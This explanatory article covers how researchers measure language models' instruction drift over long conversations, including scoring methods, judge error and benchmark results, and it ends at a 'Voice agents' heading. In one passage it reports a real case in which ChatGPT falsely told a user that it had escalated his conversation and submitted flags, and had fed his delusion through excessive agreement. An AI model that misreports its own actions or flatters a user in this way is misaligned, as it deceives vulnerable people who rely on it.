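# Measuring whether language models keep to instructions and stay consistent over long conversations

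## What does it mean for a model to keep to its instructions over a long conversation?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often give them instructions that should hold for a whole conversation, such as to answer in French, play a strict examiner or avoid a certain subject. A model may follow such an instruction in its first reply and break it in its fortieth. Researchers try to detect and count these failures, and to find out whether they become more common as a conversation gets longer.

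A chatbot's operator, the company or developer that sets it up, tends to assume that the chatbot will follow an instruction given at the start of a conversation until the end. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, using instructions as simple as "Always reply in French". LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, two popular models of the time, strayed from their instructions within eight exchanges, an effect the researchers called instruction drift. Models are much better now, but measured compliance still often falls as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) found such a decline over 50 exchanges, though *ComplexIF* (2026) found none between 4 and 10.

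### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, so turn 10 is the tenth such exchange. (Li and colleagues call this a round and use "turn" for a single message.) Before turn 1 there is usually a system prompt, a text that sets rules or a role for the model. The operator usually writes it, and users often don't see it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts one at the start of every conversation in its own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt supplies facts such as the names of current products and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually.

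In an invented example, an online clothing shop's assistant runs on a language model. Its system prompt contains three rules: quote prices only in euros, write each price with the euro sign and two decimals, and serve customers as a formal, courteous clerk would. In turn 1, a customer asks about a winter coat, and the assistant replies that it costs €89.00. In turn 3, the customer asks about returns. The assistant looks up the shop's terms and answers that the customer may return the coat within 30 days. The conversation then covers sizes, a scarf, delivery times and how to wash wool. In turn 24, the customer asks again for the price of the coat and how long they would have to return it.

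Between turn 3 and turn 24 the model itself retains nothing. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". The shop's software therefore has to supply the earlier conversation every time. If $s$ is the system prompt, $u_i$ the customer's message in turn $i$ and $r_i$ the reply to it, the full input at turn $n$ is

$$s,\ u_1,\ r_1,\ u_2,\ r_2,\ \ldots,\ u_{n-1},\ r_{n-1},\ u_n$$

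and the model generates $r_n$ from that. The guide illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The request that ends with "Orange." also has to carry "knock knock" and "Who's there?", or the model would have no way to tell that a joke was under way. OpenAI can store the history on the developer's behalf, but it still bills all the earlier text as input at every turn.

The model receives its own earlier replies as input, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that these can mislead it. The model may not even have written all of them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's account of how its models should behave, notes that developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never generated.

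In a prefilled history, a person or another model has written the earlier turns in advance, and the tested model receives them as if the conversation had happened. In a model-generated history, the tested model writes its own replies during the test, often to a simulated user, a second language model that writes the user's messages. Another language model, the judge, may then decide whether a reply meets a given criterion. In counterfactual replay, evaluators rerun a recorded conversation with one part changed to see whether the outcome changes. Turn ablation is a form of counterfactual replay in which they delete an earlier turn or replace it with neutral text.

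Models process text as tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, and everything counts towards it, including the system prompt and the new reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text.

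The shop's conversation is far below such limits. If the system prompt has 200 tokens, each customer message 30 and each reply 120, the input at turn 24 is 200 + 23 × 150 + 30 = 3,680 tokens. But the operator's rules shrink from 87% of the input at turn 1 to about 5% at turn 24.

Conversation length is the amount of conversation before the tested reply, measured in turns or tokens. At turn 24, it is 23 turns, or 3,450 tokens. Instruction distance is how far back the instruction appears from the tested reply. The euro rule comes at the very start, so its instruction distance grows with the conversation length. If the customer makes a request in turn 20, its instruction distance at turn 24 is only four turns, even though the conversation length is 23 turns.

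### Four things that can fail to persist

The shop assistant's answer in turn 24 can go wrong in any of four ways, even if the rest of it is fine.

A model can break a format rule, which sets how a reply is written. If the instructions require prices to have a euro sign and decimals, "The coat costs 89 euros" breaks the rule even though the price and currency are right.

The model can break a restriction in the system prompt, which limits what it may do at all, for example by quoting a price in dollars when only euros are allowed. Unlike format rules, restrictions often matter only when something in the conversation gives the model a reason to break them. An assistant that has quoted euros for 23 turns may not have had a customer who wanted dollars, so a test needs to include one. The restriction still applies when the customer wants dollars. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks the operator's instructions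 above the user's.

A model can slip out of its persona, the role or character it is supposed to keep up. A persona shows more in the manner of a whole reply than in any single feature. "Hey, no worries, that coat's a steal!" is plainly out of character for the formal clerk. But the change may also be gradual, with a contraction in turn 9, an exclamation mark in turn 15 and the customer's first name in turn 24, which makes it hard to say in which turn the persona failed.

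The assistant can also break a factual commitment. A commitment is a factual claim, decision or position that the model has stated and not withdrawn. In turn 3 the assistant gave the return period as 30 days. If it gives 14 days in turn 24, it contradicts its own earlier reply but violates no rule in the system prompt, which does not mention returns. In OpenAI's ranking, a model's earlier messages carry no authority, but the commitment still matters because the customer may rely on it. If 30 days was a mistake, the assistant should correct it openly, because a silent switch leaves the customer with two answers and no way to choose between them.

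Unlike the return period, the format rule, the currency restriction and the persona all rest on standing instructions, which hold for every later reply until someone changes or withdraws them. Benchmarks often pool such different cases. For instance, Li and colleagues' 100 test prompts covered answer formats, characters, languages, multiple-choice answers and facts to memorise, so an average can hide that a model is reliable on one kind and poor on another.

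### Drift and its look-alikes

The active constraints are the standing instructions in force at a given turn, after any additions, replacements and withdrawals. The compliance rate is the share of replies that satisfy them. The per-turn compliance rate is that share computed across many conversations, separately for turn 1, turn 2 and so on. Drift is a systematic change in compliance, persona or stated positions as turns accumulate. A bad reply in turn 24 can also have causes other than drift.

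The simplest is a constant failure rate. Suppose that every reply contains a price, and that the shop assistant gets the format wrong in 5% of replies, in turn 2 just as in turn 40. The model doesn't drift, but if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ turns is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% for 10 turns and 87% for 40. A shop owner who reads whole transcripts would find most short ones clean and most long ones faulty, and could easily conclude that the model gets worse as a conversation goes on. The time to first failure, meaning the number of the turn in which the model first breaks a constraint or commitment, can mislead in the same way, because a first failure in turn 24 is compatible with a constant risk.

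Some changes in a model's behavior are legitimate. *SEQUOR* points out that users often refine, modify or even contradict their earlier requests. Say the customer asks for one-sentence answers in turn 12 and for complete washing instructions in turn 18. A long reply in turn 18 is correct, and an evaluator who still applies the turn-12 request would wrongly record a failure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats an instruction as superseded once a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant.

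That settles turn 18 but not turn 19. The customer may have wanted a longer answer only for the washing instructions, or may no longer want short answers at all. OpenAI acknowledges that a follow-up question and a change of subject can be hard to tell apart, and wants the model to lean towards assuming the earlier context still applies. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about this case, so they need to choose an interpretation before they start scoring. The customer's request for a more casual tone is easier to judge. The operator set the formal tone, and OpenAI ranks operators above users, so the assistant should stay formal.

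Finally, the relevant text may no longer be in the input. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes longer than the model can process, OpenAI truncates it, prioritising the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. On paid Claude plans with code execution enabled, Claude summarises earlier messages as a conversation approaches the limit, though Anthropic keeps the full history so Claude can refer back to it. Operators may also shorten the history long before it reaches the limit, since every extra token adds expense and delay.

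OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide for developers that uses customer service as its example, describes two ways to do this. One is trimming, which keeps only the last few turns. If the shop keeps eight, the sentence about 30 days is no longer in the input by turn 12, and in turn 24 the assistant can look the terms up again or guess. The euro rule remains because the guide's software keeps the operator's instructions separate from the history it trims. Trimming can therefore make a model appear to follow its rules perfectly while neglecting its promises.

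The other method replaces older turns with a summary. The guide warns that subtle constraints may be lost and that a wrong fact in the summary can affect everything after it. Its sample summary prompt limits the summary to 200 words under eight headings, such as the customer's device, the steps tried so far and the next recommended step. None is for promises made to the customer or the customer's style preferences.

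Whether the model ignored the 30 days or never received them makes no difference to the customer, but it matters to an evaluator because lost text has to be fixed in the shop's software. To tell which happened, the evaluator needs a log of the model's exact input at each turn, not just the transcript on the customer's screen.

### What is at stake

If a model gives the wrong return period, the shop may have to pay a refund or may lose a customer, but the stakes are much higher in some long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and added that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period,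 it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

OpenAI runs ChatGPT, so its admission deserves weight, but the company gave no failure rate and did not say how long a conversation runs before the trouble begins. The admission also concerns behaviour that OpenAI trained into the model, whereas the shop's rules exist only as text in the conversation, and one could weaken without the other. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Later still, when GPT-5.5 Instant was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI described recognising risks that only become clear over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge".

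In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, came to believe while talking to ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange ran to more than a million words over 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly…*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

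After Brooks saw through the delusion, he wanted to tell OpenAI about it. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When he asked about the status a few hours later, it said that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not trigger such a review. A test of consistency alone would have passed the second reply because it agreed with the first, so evaluators have to score truth separately.

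Length may well have contributed to the spiral. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory and correct course. But there are other possible causes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed the model's excessive tendency to agree with Brooks. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how ChatGPT handles distress. It is also unclear how much of the earlier text ChatGPT still received by the end, since a million words exceed even a million-token window.

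WAER (2026) reported that Brooks stopped believing the claims after he took them to Google's chatbot Gemini and eventually got the reply that they were not possible. The fresh conversation, the change of model, or both could explain this. A fair comparison would put the same claims to the same version of ChatGPT, with and without the preceding weeks of conversation.

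## How is a single reply checked against the instructions in force?

To check a reply, an evaluator lists the constraints in force at that turn, tests the reply against each one, and combines the verdicts into a score. An error at any of these steps can later look like drift in the model's behavior.

### Listing the active constraints

By turn 24, the online shop's customer has changed several instructions, so the list of those in force is not the same at every turn. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) tracks such changes by giving each instruction a record of its wording, its source, the turn it came from, how long it should last and its status, which is one of six. An instruction is active while it applies, superseded when a newer one replaces it, revoked when the user withdraws it, and expired when its time runs out. A conditional instruction is dormant until its condition holds. An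 instruction has the status "conflict" when one from a higher authority overrides it.

Seven actions update the records: adding an instruction, overriding one, revoking one, making a temporary exception, setting a condition, letting an instruction expire, and reaffirming one, which changes nothing. If the shop's customer makes a few more requests than before, the records at turn 24 might look like this:

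| Instruction | Source | Status at turn 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only in euros | operator, system prompt | active |
| Euro sign and two decimals | operator, system prompt | active |
| Formal, courteous tone | operator, system prompt | active |
| One-sentence answers | customer, turn 12 | active again after an exception in turn 18 |
| Old price for any item on sale | customer, turn 14 | dormant, as the coat is not on sale |
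| Complete washing instructions | customer, turn 18 | expired |
| A wool-care tip in every reply | customer, turn 19 | revoked in turn 22 |
| Casual tone | customer, turn 20 | conflict with the operator's formal tone |

The reply has to satisfy all four active instructions, and "The coat costs €89.00, and you may return it within 30 days" does. The 30-day return period is a commitment, so checking it requires other tools.

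In the table, turn 18 is a temporary exception. An evaluator who took it for an override would accept a five-sentence reply in turn 24. Yang uses one language model to maintain the records and another to check each update for this kind of mistake, but both can still be wrong. Yang's task was also easier than evaluating real transcripts, because the method was used to produce training data from simulated dialogues, in which the simulated user chose beforehand what kind of change to make.

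Under this scheme, a reply can fail by violating an active constraint, which Yang calls omission, or by still following one that no longer applies, which is residue. A wool-care tip in turn 24 would be residue, and a score based only on active constraints would not count it.

Residue is hard to measure because a reply may match an old instruction by accident. Suppose a user bans the first person and then lifts the ban. A later reply without "I" doesn't prove residue, since the model may have had no reason to use the word. Yang therefore leaves out inactive instructions that only forbid something, which make up 38% of inactive entries in the data. Similarly, if a user raises a 500-word limit to 800, a 400-word reply satisfies both limits, so it doesn't count as residue.

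For the instructions that remain, the score of a reply is

$$\text{score} = \bar{s}_A - 0.2 \cdot \frac{\text{inactive instructions still followed}}{\text{inactive instructions checked}}$$

where $\bar{s}_A$ is the average result on the active constraints. Say the shop's assistant squeezes a wool-care tip into its one sentence. It meets all four active constraints, but follows one of the two inactive instructions in the table that can be checked (the tip and the washing instructions). Its score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and Yang only accepts replies above 0.95.

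### Programs and judges

Evaluators use either a program or a judge to test a reply against a constraint. Yang uses programs to check format, length, keywords and language, and a judge to check style, tone and content. In the shop example, a few lines of code can find every price and check for the euro sign and two decimals, while a judge decides whether the reply sounds like a courteous clerk.

A program gives the same verdict every time, and it can be stricter than most readers. One *ComplexIF* task required the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", and the program marked this as a failure. Word counts and keyword searches would not reliably catch some other violations. In another task, the system prompt limited the assistant's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and told it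 to admit this when asked about later ones. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro confidently presented "the absolute latest playbook".

Programs have bugs and blind spots too. *ComplexIF* dropped a check on nested bullet points because the program rejected any reply with an asterisk elsewhere, for example in bold text. After an update to the checking code, three of the benchmark's own reference answers no longer passed. The checker itself is therefore worth testing. For *Hy-MultiTurn*, a benchmark of long Chinese conversations, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran their program on replies that deserved full marks and on deliberately damaged ones, and looked for correct replies that it had failed.

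Evaluators also need a rule for replies to which a constraint doesn't apply. The washing instructions in turn 18 contain no price, so they can't break the euro rule. If the evaluator counts that as a pass and the customer asks about prices less often later, compliance will appear to improve. *SEQUOR* reduces the problem by keeping only constraints that fit at least 70% of the tasks it tried. It also drops constraints that models tend to satisfy without being told, such as answering in proper English.

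A judge's input affects how hard its task is and which constraints it can check. *SEQUOR* gives its judge one reply and one constraint, without the conversation. *ComplexIF* gives its judges the whole conversation and asks for verdicts on all of a task's judged criteria at once. *SEQUOR*'s narrower question is easier, but it only works for constraints that make sense on their own. For example, a judge given only the latest reply cannot tell whether the assistant has quoted the same price as before.

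Some judges also give partial marks. Yang's judge scores each constraint as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, but makes most of its mistakes at 0.25 and 0.5. Yang therefore counts an old instruction as still followed only if it scores at least 0.75. Without that threshold, judge noise alone was enough to reject 78% of turns with 18 inactive instructions.

### Combining the verdicts

*SEQUOR* and *ComplexIF* both use all-or-nothing scoring, in which a reply passes only if it satisfies every active constraint. If $v_j$ is 1 when the reply meets constraint $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the result for $k$ constraints is the product

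$$\text{pass} = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_k$$

and a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the model meets each constraint with probability $q$ and the failures are independent, the chance of passing is $q^k$. With three constraints, each met 95% of the time, that is $0.95^3$, or 86%. With ten it is 60%.

Failures are rarely quite independent. If three constraints each fail in 5% of replies, 85% of replies pass when the failures never overlap and 95% pass when they always do. Independence predicts about 86%, which is close to the worst case. *ComplexIF* compared its results with the $q^k$ prediction and found that every model did better, by about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. The likely reason is that some tasks make every constraint harder to meet, so failures tend to occur in the same replies.

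All-or-nothing scores also exaggerate small changes. If compliance with each of three constraints slips from 95% to 90% over a conversation, the share of fully correct replies falls by 13 points, from 86% to 73%. The score can also fall when the model hasn't got worse at anything. If a user starts with one constraint and later adds a second and a third, a model that meets each of them 95% of the time will see its score fall from 95% to 90% to 86%. Some of *SEQUOR*'s tests add constraints this way, so part of the decline in those tests comes from the scoring rule.

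Partial credit avoids both effects by measuring the share of constraints that a reply satisfies. It can be much higher than the all-or-nothing score. When Yang ran the open model Qwen3-32B on *SEQUOR*, the model satisfied 79% of the constraints, but only 56% of its replies satisfied all of them.

Partial credit can hide a decisive error. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user mentions a cat early on and asks for flower recommendations more than 40 turns later. A reply that recommends ten attractive, easy flowers is useless if one of them is the lily, which is toxic to cats. Their benchmark therefore reports a strict score, which requires everything to be right, alongside a weighted share of correct items. Some tasks also have a gate, a criterion so important that failing it sets both scores to zero. They left gates out of other tasks because a gate treats one mistake the same as twenty.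 GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, got everything right in 41.1% of its replies.

The strict score is closer to what the shop owner cares about, since a wrong price is a problem even in a polite reply. But to find out whether the model drifts, an evaluator should also plot each constraint separately. The plots can show whether the strict score fell because the model increasingly breaks one constraint or because the list of constraints grew longer.

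### How reliable are the judges?

*SEQUOR* tested four candidate judges on answers for which the right verdict was known. For each of 500 pairs of a constraint and a task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 each wrote one answer meant to obey the constraint and one meant to violate it. The researchers inspected a sample of these answers by hand. GPT-oss-120B, the judge chosen for the main experiments, accepted 88.3% of the obeying answers and rejected 98.8% of the violating ones. GLM-4.7 was the most accurate, accepting 91.1% and rejecting 98.6%, but GPT-oss-120B was more efficient.

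So the judge is much more likely to fail a good reply than to pass a bad one. But some answers that were meant to obey may not have done so, in which case the judge was right to reject them. The 98.8% may also be too high, because a model that breaks a rule on purpose probably does so more obviously than one that slips in turn 40. *SEQUOR* had also already removed the constraints on which its judges often disagreed, so the remaining ones were easier to judge than most.

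*ComplexIF* tested how much the choice of judge matters by having Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-oss-120B grade the same saved replies from 14 models. The gap between a model's scores from the most lenient and the strictest judge averaged 7.1 points and ranged from 5.0 to 8.7. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's own replies scored 82.0% when it was the judge and 73.3% when GPT-5.5 was. But the three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same order.

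They agreed less well on individual criteria. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 93% to 95% of judged items, which sounds high. But about 90% of items pass under any judge, so two judges who handed out passes at random at that rate would already agree about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

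A chance-corrected agreement score is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *ComplexIF* reports scores from 0.53 to 0.64, which indicate moderate agreement. The disagreements probably average out over thousands of items, but a single verdict is weak evidence that a model has broken a rule.

Unlike *SEQUOR*'s test, this comparison had no known right answers, so it shows how far judges differ but not which of them is right. A 7-point difference between two studies of long conversations may come entirely from their use of different judges.

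Judging whole conversations is harder. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations in which one had a single planted flaw, such as a reply that ignored an early instruction. To score, a judge had to pick the better conversation and identify both the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-oss-120B, which did well on *SEQUOR*'s narrow question, ranked near the bottom. Better prompts may not help much, since four rewrites of the prompt still left Claude Opus 4.7 less accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Rankings also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written and seventh on those written by Opus 4.7.

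### What judge error does to a curve

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula that links the true compliance rate to the one a judge reports. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $q_1$ the share of good replies that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of bad replies that it rejects. The judge passes some good replies and, by mistake, some bad ones, so the expected reported rate is

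$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose true compliance with a single constraint falls from 95% in turn 1 to 70% in turn 50. With the judge error rates from *SEQUOR*, measured compliance would be 0.95 × 0.883 + 0.05 × 0.012 = 84% in turn 1 and 0.70 × 0.883 + 0.30 × 0.012 = 62% in turn 50. Measured compliance would be too low throughout, and the decline would appear to be about 22 points instead of 25.

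Rearranging the formula gives $p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\theta + (1 - q_0)$, so any change in the true rate is multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.871 here. This factor is between 0 and 1 for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance. If the error rates stay constant, a decline therefore looks smaller than it is, and a flat true rate still gives a flat reported rate. An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve for $\theta$ to recover the true rates of 95% and 70%.

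The judge's error has to be constant for the whole check, but with all-or-nothing scoring it grows with the number of constraints. If the judge wrongly fails 11.7% of good replies on each constraint, and these errors are independent, a perfect reply passes with one constraint 88% of the time but with three only 69%. If a user starts with one constraint and adds two more, a flawless model could therefore appear to decline by almost 20 points. The effect in *SEQUOR* is probably smaller, because it kept only sets of three constraints that its judges had found achievable in most tasks.

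If the judge's error rate changes with the turn number, compliance can appear to decline even with a single constraint. Suppose the model complies 95% of the time throughout, but the judge accepts 88.3% of good replies in turn 1 and only 75% in turn 50. The reported rate falls from 84% to 71%. This could happen if the judge reads the whole conversation and becomes less accurate as it grows, or if later replies are longer and harder to assess. Conversely, if violations become subtler over time and the judge misses more of them, the reported rate may not show a real decline.

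*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison of two models can be badly wrong when the judge's error rates differ between them. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Qwen, but hardly at all for Gemma. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points. The study compared models rather than turns in a conversation, but the same formula applies to early and late replies.

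Evaluators can guard against this by having people label a sample of early replies and a separate sample of late ones, then calculating the judge's error rates for each. In one example from Lee and colleagues, with a less accurate judge than *SEQUOR*'s, it took about 200 labelled replies to narrow a single compliance rate to a 10-point range. *SEQUOR*'s judge never receives the earlier conversation, so its input does not grow with the turn number. But the answers used to test it all came from single-turn prompts, so its error rates on replies from turn 50 have not been measured.

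## How far does compliance fall as conversations get longer?

In tests that run to 50 turns, most models comply much less often at the end than at the start. The drops range from under 5 percentage points to more than 90, depending on the model and on whether the user keeps adding instructions.

### Early measurements

Li and colleagues tracked one instruction through a whole conversation by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight exchanges. One copy, the agent, had the instruction in its system prompt, such as to reply in French. The other played the user and had its own instruction, such as to respond with lots of joy. Afterwards, the researchers went back to each exchange, replaced the user's message with a fixed probe question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?") and had the agent answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French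 instruction, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was in French.

The probe question keeps the difficulty constant. In an ordinary conversation, the eighth message may be harder to answer in French than the first, for example if the user wants help with an English letter. Because the probe and its answer don't stay in the transcript, testing the agent in exchange 3 has no effect on exchange 4.

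Across 200 conversations with randomly paired system prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction. It also began to follow the instruction given to the chatbot playing the user, without being told to. The researchers repeated the test with an empty system prompt for the user and concluded that the user's instruction had not caused the drift. They suspected that the model's attention to its own system prompt weakens as the conversation gets longer. The test differs from real use because two chatbots discussing celebrity culture have no task to finish.

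In *Multi-IF*, He, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. They prepared the user's messages in advance, the tested model wrote its own replies, and programs checked those replies. Every model did worse with each turn. Averaged across languages, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.7% in turn 1, 78.3% in turn 2 and 70.7% in turn 3, and GPT-4o fell from 84.3% to 63.1%. The decline varied widely by language, with o1-preview losing 8 points in English and 30 in Russian between the first and last turns.

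However, each new turn in *Multi-IF* also adds an instruction, so by turn 3 a model has more instructions to follow as well as a longer conversation. The scoring amplifies the effect of these added instructions, because two of the four measures in the average require the model to satisfy every instruction so far. Suppose each turn adds one instruction and o1-preview follows each one 87.7% of the time, regardless of the conversation's length. If the failures are independent, those two measures still fall to $0.877^3$, or 67%, by turn 3, which lowers the overall average to about 78%. On this rough calculation, the scoring rule could account for more than half of the 17-point drop. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since *Multi-IF* also found that models increasingly broke instructions they had followed in earlier turns.

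*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this scoring problem by giving partial credit. In its conversations about images, the user added instructions about the answer format between questions. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 81% of the instructions in turn 1 and 64% in turn 20. The models became less likely to follow each instruction, but this could be because they had more instructions to follow at once rather than because the conversation was longer.

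The best models have since become much better at short tests of this kind. In *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark that also adds instructions over three turns, Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 100% in turn 1 to 96% in turn 3. But the open model Qwen3-235B, with reasoning turned on, fell from 92% to 68%.

An evaluator can test the effect of length by giving a single instruction in turn 1 and never changing it. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) did this in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, using prefilled histories assembled from trivia questions or everyday dialogues. They tested four older open models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families after 10, 25 and 50 turns, with 280 test conversations at each length, and scored only the final reply. Compliance fell as the conversations grew, and it was far lower when the prefilled replies had broken the instruction. Even the 50-turn histories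 averaged under 5,000 tokens, so compliance can fall in conversations that fill only a small part of a modern context window.

### Fifty turns in SEQUOR

*SEQUOR* has the most detailed curves of compliance over a conversation. It has 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, split into seven test sets of 200. The constraints come from real chats between people and language models in 2023, and range from "Write 2 paragraphs" to "All responses must be snarky". A language model wrote the user's messages in advance, based on what a particular person might ask an assistant during the day. The tested model then wrote all 50 replies in each conversation.

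No question depends on an earlier answer, so every model can be sent the same user messages. This makes the comparison fair, but the user never reacts to what the model writes. A real customer who asked for two paragraphs and got five might complain, and the model might then do better. The curves therefore show how models behave when nobody corrects them.

The test sets differ in when the user introduces constraints. The table shows how many percentage points the share of fully compliant replies fell between turn 1 and turn 50. The averages cover ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was the best overall. Two of the test sets come in five-turn and ten-turn versions, and the table shows the ten-turn versions.

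| Test set | What the user asks for | Average drop | Gemini's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | one constraint, from turn 1 | 26 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | three constraints, from turn 1 | 38 | 24 |
| Replace | one constraint, with a new one in its place every ten turns | 23 | 11.5 |
| Add | one constraint in turn 1, a second in turn 11 and a third in turn 21 | 65 | 40 |
| Everything | up to three constraints at a time, added or replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

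*SEQUOR* reports these drops with a percent sign, but they are in percentage points, so "26%" means a fall of 26 points, not 26% of the starting level. The researchers subtracted the accuracy in turn 1 from the accuracy in turn 50. This fits the results for individual models, nearly all of which are multiples of 0.5, the smallest step by which a share of 200 conversations can change.

The abstract gives quite different figures, with drops of over 11% for a single constraint, over 40% for several and over 9% when constraints change at random. The 40% and 9% match Gemini's results rather than the averages, and the 11% is close to Gemini's 10.5. Someone who read only the abstract would therefore underestimate how much a typical model in the study declined.

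The paper's introduction makes it look as if the order of constraints hardly matters, because it compares an average over all models with a result for Gemini alone. The 38% drop for three constraints at once is the average, while the drop of "above 40%" for constraints that arrive one by one is Gemini's. The average drop for added constraints, over both versions of the test, is 63 points, 25 more than for three at once. For Gemini alone, the difference is 16 points.

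Part of that difference comes from the all-or-nothing scoring, since a model in the Add test starts with one constraint and ends with three. But after the third constraint is added, when the model has as many constraints as in the Tuples test, average accuracy is lower than in Tuples. This is unexpected if accuracy depends on instruction distance, because two of the three constraints are more recent in the Add test.

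The difficulty seems to lie in following old constraints alongside a new one. The researchers likewise suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier constraints or combining them. In the Replace test, where each new constraint replaces the old one, average accuracy returns to its turn-1 level with every replacement. This makes it less likely that accuracy falls because the model copies its earlier replies, since in the Replace test too, a constraint that arrives in turn 11 follows ten replies written without it.

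The jumps in the Replace test also show that a long conversation doesn't in itself prevent a model from following an instruction. In turn 41, after 40 turns of conversation, models on average follow a new constraint about as well as they followed the first one.

Compliance with the new constraint seems to fall faster, however. Models lost about 23 points in the nine turns from turn 41 to turn 50, while in the Single test they took 49 turns to lose 26. The cancelled constraints may interfere, or a new instruction may have less effect when there is so much other text around it. The Replace test can't separate these explanations, because the number of cancelled constraints grows with the length of the conversation.

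The drop also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With a single constraint, compliance fell 54.5 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 4.5 for GLM-4.7-Flash, a drop small enough that it could be chance with 200 conversations. Larger models did not always drop less, since Gemma 3 27B fell 40 points and the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell 12.5.

A model that starts with low accuracy may show only a small drop. GPT-oss-20B lost 34.5 points with one constraint but only 23.5 with three, probably because it failed more often at the start and had less accuracy to lose. An evaluator choosing a model should therefore look at its accuracy in turn 50 as well as the change since turn 1.

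### Could the first instruction have disappeared?

*SEQUOR* has a possible flaw. When a conversation no longer fits in a model's context window, the test software uses a sliding window, which normally drops the oldest text first. In the Single and Tuples tests, the oldest text is the user's first message, which contains the constraints. If that message were dropped, the resulting fall in compliance would look exactly like drift.

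The paper acknowledges that some models ran out of space in some cases. It doesn't report how often this happened or whether the software protected the first turn, but it gives each model's average conversation length, which is enough to see where the problem is likely to be serious.

GPT-oss-120B is the model most likely to have outrun its context window. Its conversations in the Single test averaged 95,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 50,000. Most of the models have windows of between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of GPT-oss-120B's conversations would have exceeded 128,000 tokens by the end. The counts also leave out any reasoning text the model produced, which can take up more of the window. Some of the 35.5 points that GPT-oss-120B lost with a single constraint could therefore be an artefact of the test.

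This explanation fails for other models, which still had the first instruction in their input when they broke it. Gemini's conversations averaged 34,000 tokens, and its window holds more than a million. Gemma 3 27B lost 40 points even though its conversations averaged 31,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 13,000.

In the Everything test, the constraints in force are never more than 15 turns old, so a sliding window would remove much older text before it reached them. GPT-oss-120B still lost 41 points in that test, more than it lost with the single constraint from turn 1. The missing text may have distorted some results, but it can't explain the general decline.

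### Voice agents

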